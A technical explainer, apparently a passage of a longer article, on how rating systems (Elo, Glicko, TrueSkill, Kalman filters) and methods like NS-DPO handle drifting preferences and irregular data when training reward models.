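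Elo's constant step discounts old games exponentially. With K = 32 and evenly matched players, each new game multiplies the influence of earlier ones by 0.954. The discount depends on the number of later games rather than the time elapsed, so if a vendor delivers 10,000 comparisons in one week, it almost erases the influence of everything before them. In a reward model, a constant step also corrects some weights faster than others. Responses differ in length in almost every pair, whereas a privacy question might arise in one pair in a hundred. Other things equal, the step would correct an outdated weight on privacy about 100 times more slowly than one on length.

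### Why Chatbot Arena chose equal weights

Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, launched with running Elo in May 2023 and dropped it that December. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces Arena's code, which set K to 4. That gives a half-life of about 120 votes and a steady noise of about 19 points. Five models on the December leaderboard were within 16 points of one another, so noise alone could reorder them. Replaying the votes in reverse also shifted the ratings substantially, according to a demonstration recounted in the site's *Blog posts*.

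According to its announcement of the switch from Elo to Bradley-Terry, *Chatbot Arena* first tried to tune K so that ratings would be stable but new models could still climb quickly. It then averaged Elo scores over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, which already removed any extra weight on recent ones. Finally, it replaced Elo with a batch Bradley-Terry fit, because it had every vote on file, while chess federations need a method that works from the latest ratings alone, and because most of the models it ranked did not change.

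Weighting all votes equally makes ratings much more precise when the strengths being measured stay fixed. One version of GPT-4 had 11,944 votes. If its opponents were evenly matched and of known strength, weighting those votes equally would give a standard error of about 3 points, compared with Elo's 19. The average scores from the shuffled Elo and the new fit were very similar, so the main practical benefit was that confidence intervals now widened properly for models with few votes.

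When a model did change, the team rated its versions separately instead of discounting its old votes. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 on a known date in June, and Arena had been combining votes for both versions. Rated separately, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts the March version would win 57% of the time. Since the voters might also have changed over the summer, the team put the March version back on the site, and its performance held up over 1,000 new votes.

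*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes a choice between online scores, which adapt to change but never converge, and batch scores, which converge but don't adapt. The paper uses online scores to rank models, target phrases and players jointly in a red-teaming game, and batch scores to rank agents built from models, tools and frameworks.

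Arena still uses the batch method. The package behind its leaderboards, described in LMArena's *arena rank*, fits a Bradley-Terry model and reweights votes so that models with fewer battles are treated fairly. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also corrects for how often the site samples each model, but does not discount older votes. Arena occasionally makes exceptions. In July 2026, it recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July, in effect applying a sliding window to a single entry. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the change but gives no reason for it.

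Arena argues for weighting old and new comparisons equally because the items being compared stay the same. That argument doesn't apply to reward models, because the raters may drift. Arena's voters still mostly picked the stronger model as they grew harsher, and developers need similar evidence about their own raters before they can rely on equal weights.

### NS-DPO: a discount inside the loss

The fullest study of discounting in preference training is by Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), starts from a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards can change with time, but estimates only the rewards at the present step, T. The loss is

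−Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(h)

The sum runs over all comparisons, t is the time step at which the rater made the choice, and h is DPO's difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. Comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, have full weight, and γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. The same loss can train a separate reward model, with h = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected), although the experiments only trained policies directly.

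The change takes a line of code, but it also shrinks the gradients. Over 100 steps with the same number of comparisons in each, a discount of 0.95 leaves an average weight of 0.2, which reduces the gradients to about a fifth of their former size. Dividing each weight by the average corrects this. Son and colleagues made a similar correction in their synthetic tests.

Their theory splits the error in the estimated weights into two parts. Learning error comes from having a limited number of noisy choices, and would exist even if tastes never moved. Tracking error comes from labels that reflect tastes at earlier steps. Leaving out constants, the bounds are

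learning error: √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

tracking error: B/(T(1 − γ)^(3/2)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of weights, n is the number of comparisons and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail. B is the drift budget, an upper limit on the total distance that the true weights travel over the whole period. One leap and many small steps use up the same budget if they cover the same distance. The tracking bound grows as γ approaches 1. A further factor of √(T(1 − γ)), which enters when the theory converts errors in weights into lost reward, penalises discounting too heavily.

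For a known budget, the theorem sets

γ = 1 − (B/(dT))^(1/2)

The policy's regret is the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy for present tastes. The bound on this regret then shrinks as n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the n^(−1/2) rate in standard results without drift.

In the synthetic experiment below, d is 8, T is 101 and the true weights travel a distance of about 3.14, so the formula gives γ = 0.94, a half-life of 11 steps. With 4,096 weights instead of 8 and the same distance, it gives γ = 0.997, which is almost no discount over 100 steps. The language-model experiments did not use the formula.

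The guarantee also requires the total drift, B, to be limited. The full rate is d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4). If tastes keep moving at a steady pace, B and n both grow in proportion to the length of the project, so the bound rises over time instead of falling. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee when tastes keep changing in the way rating systems assume players do.

### The NS-DPO experiments

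The synthetic experiment had 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true weights stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated to a new position over the next 33, then stayed fixed again. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary DPO did worst at predicting choices at time step 101. NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, but at higher values of γ it began to resemble ordinary DPO. A sliding window eventually matched NS-DPO if it covered only the final stable period, but it took more training steps. A window of 50 time steps did worse because it included part of the rotation.

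The other experiments fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on three datasets with artificial drift:

- **UltraFeedback.** One reward model, PairRM, labelled the early comparisons and another, ArmoRM, the later ones, with the switch at step 51, 66 or 81. The team varied the share of pairs on which the two disagreed from 50% to 100%. There were 10,000 training comparisons and 500 for testing.
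- **Helpful-Harmless.** Labels came first from a helpfulness score and later from a safety score, both produced by ArmoRM, on prompts from Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data. There were 15,000 comparisons for training and 2,000 for testing.
- **GlobalOpinionQA.** In this collection of survey questions, the labels followed answers from the United States for 33 steps, then moved gradually to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The team kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries.

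When preferences switched suddenly, NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points, and the gap was widest when the switch came late and reversed most labels. The two methods performed about the same when the labels changed on at most 70% of UltraFeedback pairs, or on none. On the survey data, NS-DPO scored above 60%, while the methods without a discount scored about 55%. When preferences drifted gradually on the Helpful-Harmless data, NS-DPO's lead was more than 10 points.

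The survey experiment also tested adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn how preferences depend on it. This gave no meaningful improvement over ordinary DPO. One likely reason is that the test date, step 101, never appeared in training, so the model had to extrapolate. The result comes from one fairly small model and doesn't rule out the idea for larger ones, but it gives teams little reason to rely on timestamps in the prompt instead of a discount.

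### What simulated drift can show

Much of NS-DPO's advantage in the sudden-switch tests follows from arithmetic. On UltraFeedback γ was 0.95, and the share of the total weight that falls on labels from after the switch depends only on the date:

| Labels switch at step | Share of weight on new labels, equal weights | Share with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

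In the hardest version, every label reversed. When the switch came at step 81, ordinary DPO trained on four outdated labels for each current one and could only learn the old preference. The experiment confirms that discounting works in a language model when drift is this severe, but it doesn't measure how often real preferences reverse so completely.

The Helpful-Harmless experiments with a sudden switch used a discount of 1 − log(100)/(100 − c), where c is the step at which the labels changed. For a change at step 80, that is 0.77 if the logarithm is natural, which leaves every comparison from before the change with less than 1% of the weight of the newest. A real team would not know c, and if it did, it could simply drop the earlier data.

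The gradual version on the same dataset has a different problem. The blend should move from the old reward to the new one between steps 33 and 66, but the equation swaps the two proportions. As printed, it would jump to the new reward at step 33, slide back to the old one, and jump to the new one again at step 66. This may be only a misprint, so anyone relying on that result should check which version the published code runs.

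The wide tolerance for different discounts may also be specific to the synthetic test. At γ = 0.5, the fit has about as much noise as one based on 60 comparisons, which can be enough for eight weights but not for thousands. Tastes also stopped changing 34 steps before the end, so a very short memory could do little harm.

Son and colleagues conclude that discounting won't hurt when drift is absent or negligible, but their stationary test is too small to support such a general claim. With 500 test comparisons, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2 percentage points, so the test could miss a small loss in accuracy. A discount of 0.95 per step over 100 steps makes 10,000 comparisons about as informative as 3,900. The effect may go unnoticed in a project with plenty of data, but it could be noticeable in one with few comparisons in an important category.

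In the UltraFeedback and Helpful-Harmless tests, the team also assigned dates to comparisons at random, so only the labels changed over time. In a real project, old comparisons often cover different prompts and weaker responses, and discounting them leaves the model with less information about those cases. Reward models probably also label comparisons more consistently than people do, and discounting old comparisons quickly does more harm when labels are noisier.

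### Newer approaches

The more recent *PEARL* (2026) is designed for cases where only some users' preferences change, so discounting everyone's old data at the same rate would waste good evidence. Its drift is also simulated. In the main experiments, some users reverse their preferences abruptly. In a more gradual test, 75% of users change over three training epochs. Every method declines sharply during the change, but by the tenth epoch *PEARL* leads a greedy baseline by 3.6 points.

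Even that test is less gradual than it looks. It blends each option's original reward with a mirrored reward that makes the best option the worst. A user's ranking of the options stays the same while the mirrored reward makes up less than half of the blend, and reverses completely once it makes up more than half. The reversal happens between the first and second epochs.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes that, instead of being retrained, a model infer the reward from a set of recent preferences in its input, which amounts to a very short sliding window. The paper finds that choices alone are not enough, and shows in theory that adding response times makes the reward identifiable. Most preference datasets would need a new field for response times before a team could try this.

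One experiment tested drift that arose naturally, though in problem difficulty rather than preferences. As a reasoning model trains, problems that were hard for it become easy, so estimates of their difficulty go out of date. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) tracked difficulty on a number puzzle called Countdown, giving older feedback less weight. Performance dropped significantly without this discount. Using only the current feedback also did worse and made the estimates unstable. An intermediate discount worked best, as in the Elo calculation.

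### Choosing a treatment

Equal weights are the right starting point because they need no tuning. The team should move away from them only if raters' answers on the stored pairs that they judge repeatedly shift in a consistent direction, beyond ordinary noise. Otherwise, it can keep refitting on all the comparisons.

If the answers changed on a known date, such as when new labelling instructions came in, the team should start a window at that date and relabel any older pairs it still needs. If the answers changed gradually over months, an exponential discount fits better. A constant step makes sense when the team can't store old comparisons or needs quick updates between full refits. It is harder to justify in reward modelling than in chess, since most developers keep their data.

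The effect of a discount depends on the length of its time step. A discount of 0.95 per week halves a comparison's weight in about three months, while 0.95 per month takes more than a year.

| Discount per step | Half-life (steps) | Total weight (steps) | Same noise as this many steps at equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 39 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 50 | 99 |

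The team can use the last column to find the lowest weekly discount that keeps enough comparisons. To find how many are enough, it can train the model on random subsets of its data and see where accuracy levels off. If that happens at about 20,000 comparisons and raters supply 500 a week, the model needs the equivalent of 40 weeks of comparisons, so a weekly discount much below 0.95 would keep too few. Rare but important categories need a separate count. If one comparison in a hundred concerns medical advice, a discount of 0.95 keeps the equivalent of 195 medical comparisons.

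Above that limit, the team can try a few half-lives and keep the one that best predicts later choices, or estimate the rate of drift from the data as Glicko-2 does. If tastes change too fast for even the shortest half-life above the limit to track, the team has to collect new comparisons faster, because shortening the half-life further would reduce the error from outdated comparisons but increase the error from having too few.

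## Track uncertainty when comparisons arrive irregularly

A discount sets how much an old comparison counts, but it doesn't give the resulting score a margin of error. This matters little when comparisons arrive at a steady rate, because the score is then about equally reliable every week. Labelling projects seldom run that evenly, since a vendor may deliver a large batch one week and nothing for the next two months, and some kinds of prompt arrive only when a product team requests them. After a long gap, the old score is less reliable, so the next few results should change it more. Glicko, TrueSkill and related systems do this by storing a variance with each score.

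### Predict, then update

All of these systems approximate the same state-space model. A player's strength before any games has a normal prior with mean m and variance v. Between games, strength follows a random walk. Over an elapsed time Δ, it changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance τ²Δ, where τ² is the drift variance. Each result depends on current strength through the logistic curve.

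To process a result, the system first predicts, carrying the old estimate forward to the date of the game:

m stays the same, and v⁻ = v + τ²Δ

Then it updates. If p is the predicted chance of beating an opponent of known strength, and S is the result, then on the natural scale

1/v_new = 1/v⁻ + p(1 − p)

m_new = m + v_new × (S − p)

The first line adds up information, measured as the inverse of the variance. An even game adds 0.25, and a game with a 90% favourite adds only 0.09. The second line is Elo's update with v_new as the learning rate, so Elo's K is a variance that never changes. K = 32 is a learning rate of 0.18, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.43, or about 75 rating points.

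The update is approximate because a normal curve multiplied by a logistic curve is no longer normal. The formulas substitute the normal curve that matches the product's slope and curvature at the old mean. Glickman (2025) points out in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that the prediction is exact whenever the previous estimate was normal. Duffield and colleagues add that a system needs only each player's last estimate and its date, because it can wait until the player's next match to calculate how much the variance has grown.

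The logistic curve can also be replaced. Glickman's 2025 system for the International Correspondence Chess Federation, where about 95% of games between top players end in a draw, makes a draw more likely as the players' strength rises. Meta's raters similarly called more pairs nearly equal as the responses improved, so a reward model that uses "about the same" votes might need a term that makes ties more likely as quality rises.

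### A calendar gap is not a gap in games

Elo updates ratings only after games, so a player who misses a year returns with the same rating and K they had before. FiveThirtyEight's schedule makes this worse, because a veteran of 500 matches returns with a K of 21, one of the smallest, when their current strength is uncertain.

Tennis Abstract's *Handling Injuries and Absences With Tennis Elo* examined every break of eight weeks or more in the history of the men's tour by a player rated at least 1900. The old rating overestimated the player's chance of winning the first match back by about 25%. This overestimate was around 17% after breaks of eight to ten weeks and nearly 50% after breaks of 30 to 52 weeks. Players came back about 100 rating points lower after eight weeks and 150 lower after almost a year.

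The random walk accounts for only part of this. It widens the uncertainty but leaves the mean where it was, as if a player were equally likely to return better or worse. The site tested lowering the rating and raising K, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result, where lower is better. Over about 500 first matches back, lowering the rating improved the score from 0.192 to 0.173. Over the next 19 matches of each comeback, it improved the score from 0.195 to 0.191, and also raising K by half brought it to 0.190. Doubling K instead undid the gain. Raising K without lowering the rating did not help. The site's author had tried for years to adapt Glicko to tennis without much success.

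The reason for a gap therefore matters. When tennis stopped for six months in 2020, Tennis Abstract argued that healthy players should lose fewer rating points than injured ones, but that a higher K still made sense. The same reasoning applies to reward models. If labelling paused because a contract ran out, nobody knows which way tastes have moved, so wider uncertainty is the right response. If the pause ended with new instructions, the scores have probably shifted in a particular direction, and wider uncertainty alone won't correct them.

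### Glicko's formulas

Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls it Elo's fundamental weakness that it treats all ratings as equally precise. The original Glicko system, which Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, derived from a state-space model for populations of tens of thousands of players, attaches a rating deviation (RD) to each rating. A player who has been idle for t periods gets

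RD = √(RD² + c²t), up to a maximum of 350

Here c² is the drift variance in squared rating points, and 350 is the RD of a newcomer. One way to choose c is to decide how long it takes for an old rating to become worthless. If an RD of 50 should rise to 350 over 100 idle periods, then

c = √((350² − 50²)/100) = √1,200 = 34.6

The RD grows fastest at the start, reaching 61 after one idle period, 120 after ten and 250 after fifty. Fitting c to data can give much slower growth. In *Glicko-Boost*, Glickman let the growth depend on a player's rating and RD, and fitted the formula to international chess results. The fitted values put c at about 18 points a month for nearly everyone, and at that rate the same rise would take almost 30 years.

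A result against an opponent of uncertain strength is weaker evidence, so Glicko discounts it by

g(RD) = 1/√(1 + 3q²RD²/π²), where q = ln(10)/400 = 0.00576

This factor is 0.99 for an opponent with an RD of 50, 0.84 for an RD of 200 and 0.67 for an RD of 350. It also pulls the expected score towards 50%:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−g(RD_opp) × (r − r_opp)/400))

After a period's games, the new RD and rating are

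1/RD_new² = 1/RD² + q² Σ g² E(1 − E)

r_new = r + q × RD_new² × Σ g(S − E)

with the sums running over the games. These are the two update lines from above in chess units, with g added.

Glickman's standard illustration, which the blog post *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* reproduces, has two players rated 1700. One plays every weekend, and the other has just returned after many years and wins their game. Elo moves each rating by 16 points. Suppose Glicko gives the regular player an RD of 50 and the returning player an RD of 200, which takes about 31 idle periods to reach at c = 34.6. The returning player gains 86 points and the regular player loses 6. The regular player loses so few points partly because their rating is well established and partly because losing to someone of unknown strength is weak evidence about their own strength.

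If everyone plays at a steady rate, tracking uncertainty changes almost nothing. For a player who has one even game per period against an accurately rated opponent, with c = 16, the RD settles at about 74, where its growth between games equals its reduction after each game. The rating then moves as it would in Elo with K = 31, close to the 32 that the lag-and-noise calculation gave for the same drift. This may be one reason Glicko predicts only slightly better than Elo on many datasets.

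### What rating periods gain and lose

Glicko treats all games in a rating period as simultaneous. It calculates each player's new rating from everyone's ratings at the start of the period, so the order of the games has no effect. Published ratings also stay fixed between updates. The documentation of glicko2.js, a software library, quotes Glickman's advice to choose periods with an average of at least 10 to 15 games per player for Glicko-2. The system needs several results to detect whether a player's results have become erratic.

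Batching also leaves ratings out of date until the period closes. To show a provisional rating sooner, a site has to recalculate the whole period whenever a result comes in, as the English Chess Federation's *Elo vs Glicko* (2012) notes. The online chess site Lichess updates after every game instead. According to *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, it therefore does not compute volatility as Glickman intended and relies on an artificial minimum RD.

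Simultaneous rating also uses opponents' old ratings, which don't reflect their results in the current period. Glickman justifies this when those ratings are well established and the opponents play few games in the period. For other cases, his *Glicko-Boost* adds a second pass that rates everyone again using their opponents' updated ratings. In its worked example, a player who did badly falls from 2255 to 2051 on the first pass but only to 2075 on the second, because some opponents turned out stronger than their old ratings implied.

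A more serious problem arises when a large batch meets a very uncertain rating. Suppose a newcomer rated 1500, with an RD of 350, plays ten games against opponents rated 2000 with RDs of 50, and wins five. The newcomer is probably about as strong as the opponents. But Glicko updates the rating in one large step, using the slope and curvature of the logistic curve at 1500, where the curve is nearly flat, and the new rating is 2513. Rating the same games one at a time, with wins and losses alternating, gives 1972 or 1996, depending on whether the first game was a win. The exact peak of the newcomer's rating distribution is near 1954. Repeating the batch calculation from each new estimate, with smaller steps if it overshoots, would find that peak. A team that updates a reward model in weekly batches needs the same precaution after a long gap.

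### TrueSkill and the Kalman filter

*Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021) shows how these systems relate to one another. The Kalman filter is the standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, and the paper adapts it to game results. The adapted filter stores all players' strengths in one list and describes each game by a second list, x, with +1 for one player, −1 for the other and 0 for everyone else. The dot product of the two lists is the difference between the two players' strengths. The full filter also stores a covariance matrix, with the variance of each player's strength and the covariance between each pair of players, while simpler systems keep less of this matrix.

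| System | What it stores about uncertainty | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kalman filter | A variance for each player and a covariance for each pair | Nothing, but the matrix grows with the square of the number of players |
| Glicko, TrueSkill, diagonal filter | One variance per player | Correlations between players' errors |
| Scalar filter | One variance shared by all players | Differences in how much players have played |
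| Elo | A fixed step size | Any change in uncertainty |

The scalar version suits a league in which every team plays every week. It fails in online games, where newcomers meet veterans.

TrueSkill is on the same row as Glicko and differs mainly in its curve and approximation method. With a Gaussian curve, the mean and variance of each player's updated strength have exact formulas, and TrueSkill keeps those two numbers instead of matching a slope and curvature. It widens the curve to allow for both players' uncertainty, whereas Glicko allows only for the opponent's. For teams, TrueSkill adds the members' strengths. After a match, it divides the surprise among them in proportion to their variances, so the estimated strength of a newcomer with ten times a teammate's variance moves ten times as far.

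Dropping the correlations loses some information. Once two players have met, an error in one rating tends to go with an error in the other, because the result depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Duffield and colleagues say that treating players as independent is nearly universal in this field. Storing the correlations for millions of players would be impractical. Szczecinski and Tihon note that it would also have the odd effect of changing the ratings of people who did not play.

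### Random walk or a pull towards the average

In a random walk, uncertainty grows without limit, which is why Glicko needs a cap. The usual alternative is mean-reverting drift, where strength moves part of the way back to a long-run average at each step. Each step multiplies a player's distance from that average by a factor β slightly below 1, so the variance levels off at τ²/(1 − β²).

Glickman rejected reversion for correspondence chess because it would make players' ratings drift even when they had no results. Tennis players do come back weaker after an absence, which seems to favour reversion, but the size of the decline doesn't fit. If a player rated 2100 loses 100 points in eight weeks by reverting towards 1500, they would lose about 410 points in 50 weeks with the same β. Tennis Abstract found a drop of 150 points. A single drop at the start of an absence, followed by a slow decline,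 fits the data better than steady reversion.

If a reward model's weights revert to zero, six months without privacy comparisons will gradually weaken its penalty for leaking personal data, even though no rater has changed their mind. With a random walk, the estimated penalty stays the same and its uncertainty grows. Mean reversion makes sense mainly when a team has seen tastes swing back before, and then the weights should revert to a long-run fit.

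### One reward weight, before and after a gap

The filter carries over to a reward model whose last layer is linear, with reward η · φ(x,y). The weights η take the place of the list of players' strengths. For a comparison between responses a and a′, the difference between their features takes the place of x:

u = φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′)

If V is the covariance matrix of the weights, the prediction step adds τ²Δ to each variance on its diagonal, giving V⁻. The variance of the reward gap between the two responses is s² = u · V⁻u. With S = 1 if the rater chose a and 0 otherwise, the update is

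η_new = η + V⁻u × (S − p)/(1 + p(1 − p)s²)

V_new = V⁻ − (V⁻u)(V⁻u)ᵀ × p(1 − p)/(1 + p(1 − p)s²)

Take a single weight with mean 1.0, variance 0.04 and drift variance 0.01 per week. For a pair of responses that differ by one unit on this feature, the model predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Suppose a rater picks the other. If no time has passed since the last update, the weight moves by

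0.04 × 0.73/(1 + 0.197 × 0.04) = 0.029

After nine weeks without data, the variance has grown to 0.04 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.13, and the same choice moves the weight by

0.13 × 0.73/(1 + 0.197 × 0.13) = 0.093

| | No gap | Nine weeks without data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation before the choice | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 95% range for the win rate | 65% to 80% | 57% to 85% |
| Weight after a contrary choice | 0.97 | 0.91 |
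| Weight after an expected choice | 1.01 | 1.03 |

A constant step of 0.04 would have moved the weight by 0.029 in both cases. Even after the gap, one choice lowers the predicted win rate only from 73% to 71%. It takes about 88 such comparisons to bring the variance back down to 0.04. If labelling had continued, about 25 comparisons a week would have kept it at that level.

An exponential discount also makes new data count for more after a gap, but it multiplies the stored information by γ each week, while a random walk adds a fixed amount of variance. A weekly discount of 0.8 matches the random walk in this example for one week, raising the variance from 0.04 to 0.05. After nine weeks, the discount gives a variance of 0.30 and the random walk gives 0.13. After a year, the discount has erased almost all of the old estimate, while the random walk gives a variance of 0.56, which still leaves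 about a 91% chance that the weight is positive. This slower forgetting is a reason to prefer the filter for a project with long pauses.

The filter also helps with features that come up rarely, such as privacy, which arose in one comparison in a hundred in the earlier example. Suppose there are 100 comparisons a week, each giving 0.2 units of information, and the weights on length and privacy both drift by 0.01 a week. Each week, the filter then removes about 36% of an error in the length weight and 4% of an error in the privacy weight. The privacy weight is corrected about 8 times more slowly than the length weight, compared with 100 times more slowly under a constant step. The gap is smaller because the filter keeps a larger variance for the privacy weight and so adjusts it in larger steps.

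### Thousands of weights, learned together

Rating systems can store each player's uncertainty separately without much harm, but reward weights are harder to separate. Longer answers, for example, are usually more detailed. Suppose one weight rewards length and another rewards detail, each with a variance of 0.13. Raters supply 100 comparisons in which one response is a unit higher on both features, and each comparison gives 0.2 units of information. These comparisons measure the sum of the weights well but give no information about how to divide it between them.

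A full covariance matrix captures this. The standard deviation of the sum falls from 0.51 to 0.20, while the difference's stays at 0.51. A diagonal filter, which keeps one variance per weight as Glicko does, puts both at 0.27. It therefore greatly understates the uncertainty when one answer is longer and the other more detailed. Policy training is likely to produce such pairs, because padding an answer is an easy way to exploit a reward for length.

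A covariance matrix for the 4,096 weights of a linear head has about 17 million entries and fits in 67 megabytes. For all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter network, it would have 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to store, so an exact filter is impractical. One variance per weight would fit in memory but would bring back the overconfidence just described.

Drift variance needs rescaling too. If 4,096 features each differ by about one unit between two responses, a weekly drift variance of 0.01 per weight adds 41 to the variance of the reward gap every week. That is a standard deviation of 6.4, which is larger than the reward gap behind any ordinary preference. To add only 0.01 a week to the gap's variance, the drift variance per weight must be about 4,000 times smaller.

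Unlike players, features also lose their identity when developers retrain the language model beneath the final layer. The 300th entry of φ no longer describes what it did before, so the stored means and variances lose their meaning. The developers then have to compute new features for their old comparisons and rerun the filter from the start. Between retrainings the features stay fixed, and the filter can follow only changes in taste that the features can express.

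Glicko's g has no separate counterpart in this setting. The reward model scores both responses with the same weights, so much of the uncertainty cancels when the responses have similar features, and s² already accounts for this.

### Reward heads with uncertainty, 2025–2026

Several recent methods supply the update half of the filter. Most use the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights and takes its spread from the curvature of the loss. For a linear head with a Gaussian prior of precision λ, the inverse of the covariance matrix is

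H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)uuᵀ

This adds up information the same way the one-player formula does. It doesn't include time, so a comparison from two years ago reduces the uncertainty as much as one from yesterday.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the approximation to a head of about 512 weights on a frozen language model and uses the uncertainty to decide which pairs to show people. The method works on a reward model that has already been trained. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares a head of this kind with other ways of estimating uncertainty on RewardBench, but RewardBench is a fixed set of test pairs, so it can't test whether a method copes with changing tastes.

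*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows how a team could use the uncertainty estimate during policy training. It looks at the advantage, which is roughly how much better a response scores than others to the same prompt. The chance that the advantage has the wrong sign is Φ(−z), where z is its size divided by its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An advantage one standard deviation from zero has a 16% chance of pushing the policy in the wrong direction. The paper's main method instead guards against the worst case within a set distance of the fitted weights. If drift variance were added, more signs would become doubtful after each week without data, and a team could use that to decide when to stop training on old scores.

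Other designs go beyond the last layer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reviews work that applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main network unchanged. Its own model infers a distribution over rewards from a few examples in its input. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) separates randomness in people's choices from uncertainty about the final-layer weights. This distinction is useful here because only uncertainty about the weights should grow while no data arrive.

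*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) comes closest to a complete filter. It trains a reward network with an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear models. The filter starts with a variance of 0.07 per weight and adds 0.0001 as drift. The paper describes this addition as weak regularisation that keeps the network from overfitting to the data it has seen so far, so 0.0001 is not an estimate of how fast anyone's preferences change. Much larger values stopped the network from learning, possibly because, as noted above, small drifts in many weights add up. Tiny values made the calculation numerically unstable.

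Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on raters whose preferences really drifted. The nearest case is *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026), which tracks how often a model in training solves each prompt, much as the Countdown experiment tracked difficulty. It models each prompt's success rate as a random walk on the log-odds scale and updates the estimate with a Kalman filter whenever training selects that prompt, so the gaps between updates are irregular for most prompts. The drift variance depends on the size of the latest policy update, because a bigger update probably changes more success rates. This is evidence that researchers can run such a filter inside a modern training pipeline, but not that the filter can track human taste.

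### Running the filter on a reward head

The case for a filtered reward head therefore rests on the mathematics and on the analogy with ratings. A team whose comparisons arrive steadily, on a stable mix of prompts, can expect it to do little better than discounting older comparisons. A team whose comparisons arrive unevenly, or rarely cover important topics, could try it with little work, because it can keep its existing language model and change only how it fits the last layer.

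It should freeze the features, start from a wide prior, and replay its stored comparisons in date order. Weekly batches are convenient. At the start of each week, the filter adds drift variance for the time since the last batch. It then fits all the weights jointly to the new comparisons, with the previous mean and covariance as the prior. Fitting them jointly avoids Glicko's difficulty with opponents' outdated ratings. The filter repeats the fitting step until the weights stop changing, to avoid the overshoot that raised the newcomer's rating to 2513.

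*Kalman Meets Curriculum* suggests setting the drift according to known events. A team could add several weeks' worth of variance on the day it changes vendors or issues new instructions, so that later comparisons move the weights quickly. If it also wants to know what raters preferred last spring, it can use smoothing to revise the earlier estimates with all the later data.

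## Get reliable estimates from few comparisons

Tracking uncertainty shows a team which scores rest on too little evidence, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Rating systems have the same problem when a newcomer plays a first game or a tennis player switches to grass. They compensate by using other players' results and the same player's other results, getting more information from each result, and revising old ratings when new results arrive. Sometimes the best solution is to estimate fewer quantities.

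### What a newcomer starts with

A player who wins their first three games has an infinite rating under the Bradley-Terry model alone, because every increase in the rating makes three wins more likely. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* prevents this by giving each newcomer one win and one loss against an imaginary player rated zero. If the three real opponents are also rated zero, the newcomer has four wins and one loss, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and a rating of 241.

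The strength of any such prior can be expressed as a number of games. An even game supplies 0.25 units of information, so Coulom's two imaginary games supply 0.5. Glicko's starting RD of 350 is equivalent to one even game. These priors are weak enough that a newcomer's own results soon outweigh them. TrueSkill also starts newcomers with a wide distribution, and Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008) note in *TrueSkill Through Time* that it needs no provisional period. *GitRanking* (2022), which uses TrueSkill to rank software topics, reports that about 12 comparisons are enough to place a new item. Twelve even comparisons leave a standard error of about 100 points, which is small enough to separate beginners from experts but too large to rank close rivals.

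Even a weak prior keeps strong newcomers' ratings too low at first. In *Whole History Rating*, a forum critic, pwaldron, objected that Coulom's system starts everyone at zero and so takes longer to rate stronger players accurately. If a newcomer with a true strength of 400 wins half their games against opponents of the same strength, their rating is 53 points too low after ten games and 11 points too low after fifty. For a newcomer with a true strength of 800, it is 68 points too low after ten. A better starting point would shrink these errors. According to *Skill Issues* (2024), TrueSkill 2 uses a player's experience and their skill in other game modes.

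The obvious prior for a new rater is the reward fitted to everyone else, with a variance that reflects how much raters differ. Suppose raters' weights on some feature have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the population's weight. The prior then holds 4 units of information, as much as 20 comparisons at 0.2 units each. After 20 comparisons, the estimate for the new rater is therefore about halfway between the population's weight and the weight fitted to their choices alone. A separate reward for each rater is only worth fitting if the policy will serve that person or the team wants to spot raters who differ from the rest. Otherwise, it is more useful to fit rewards to groups of raters.

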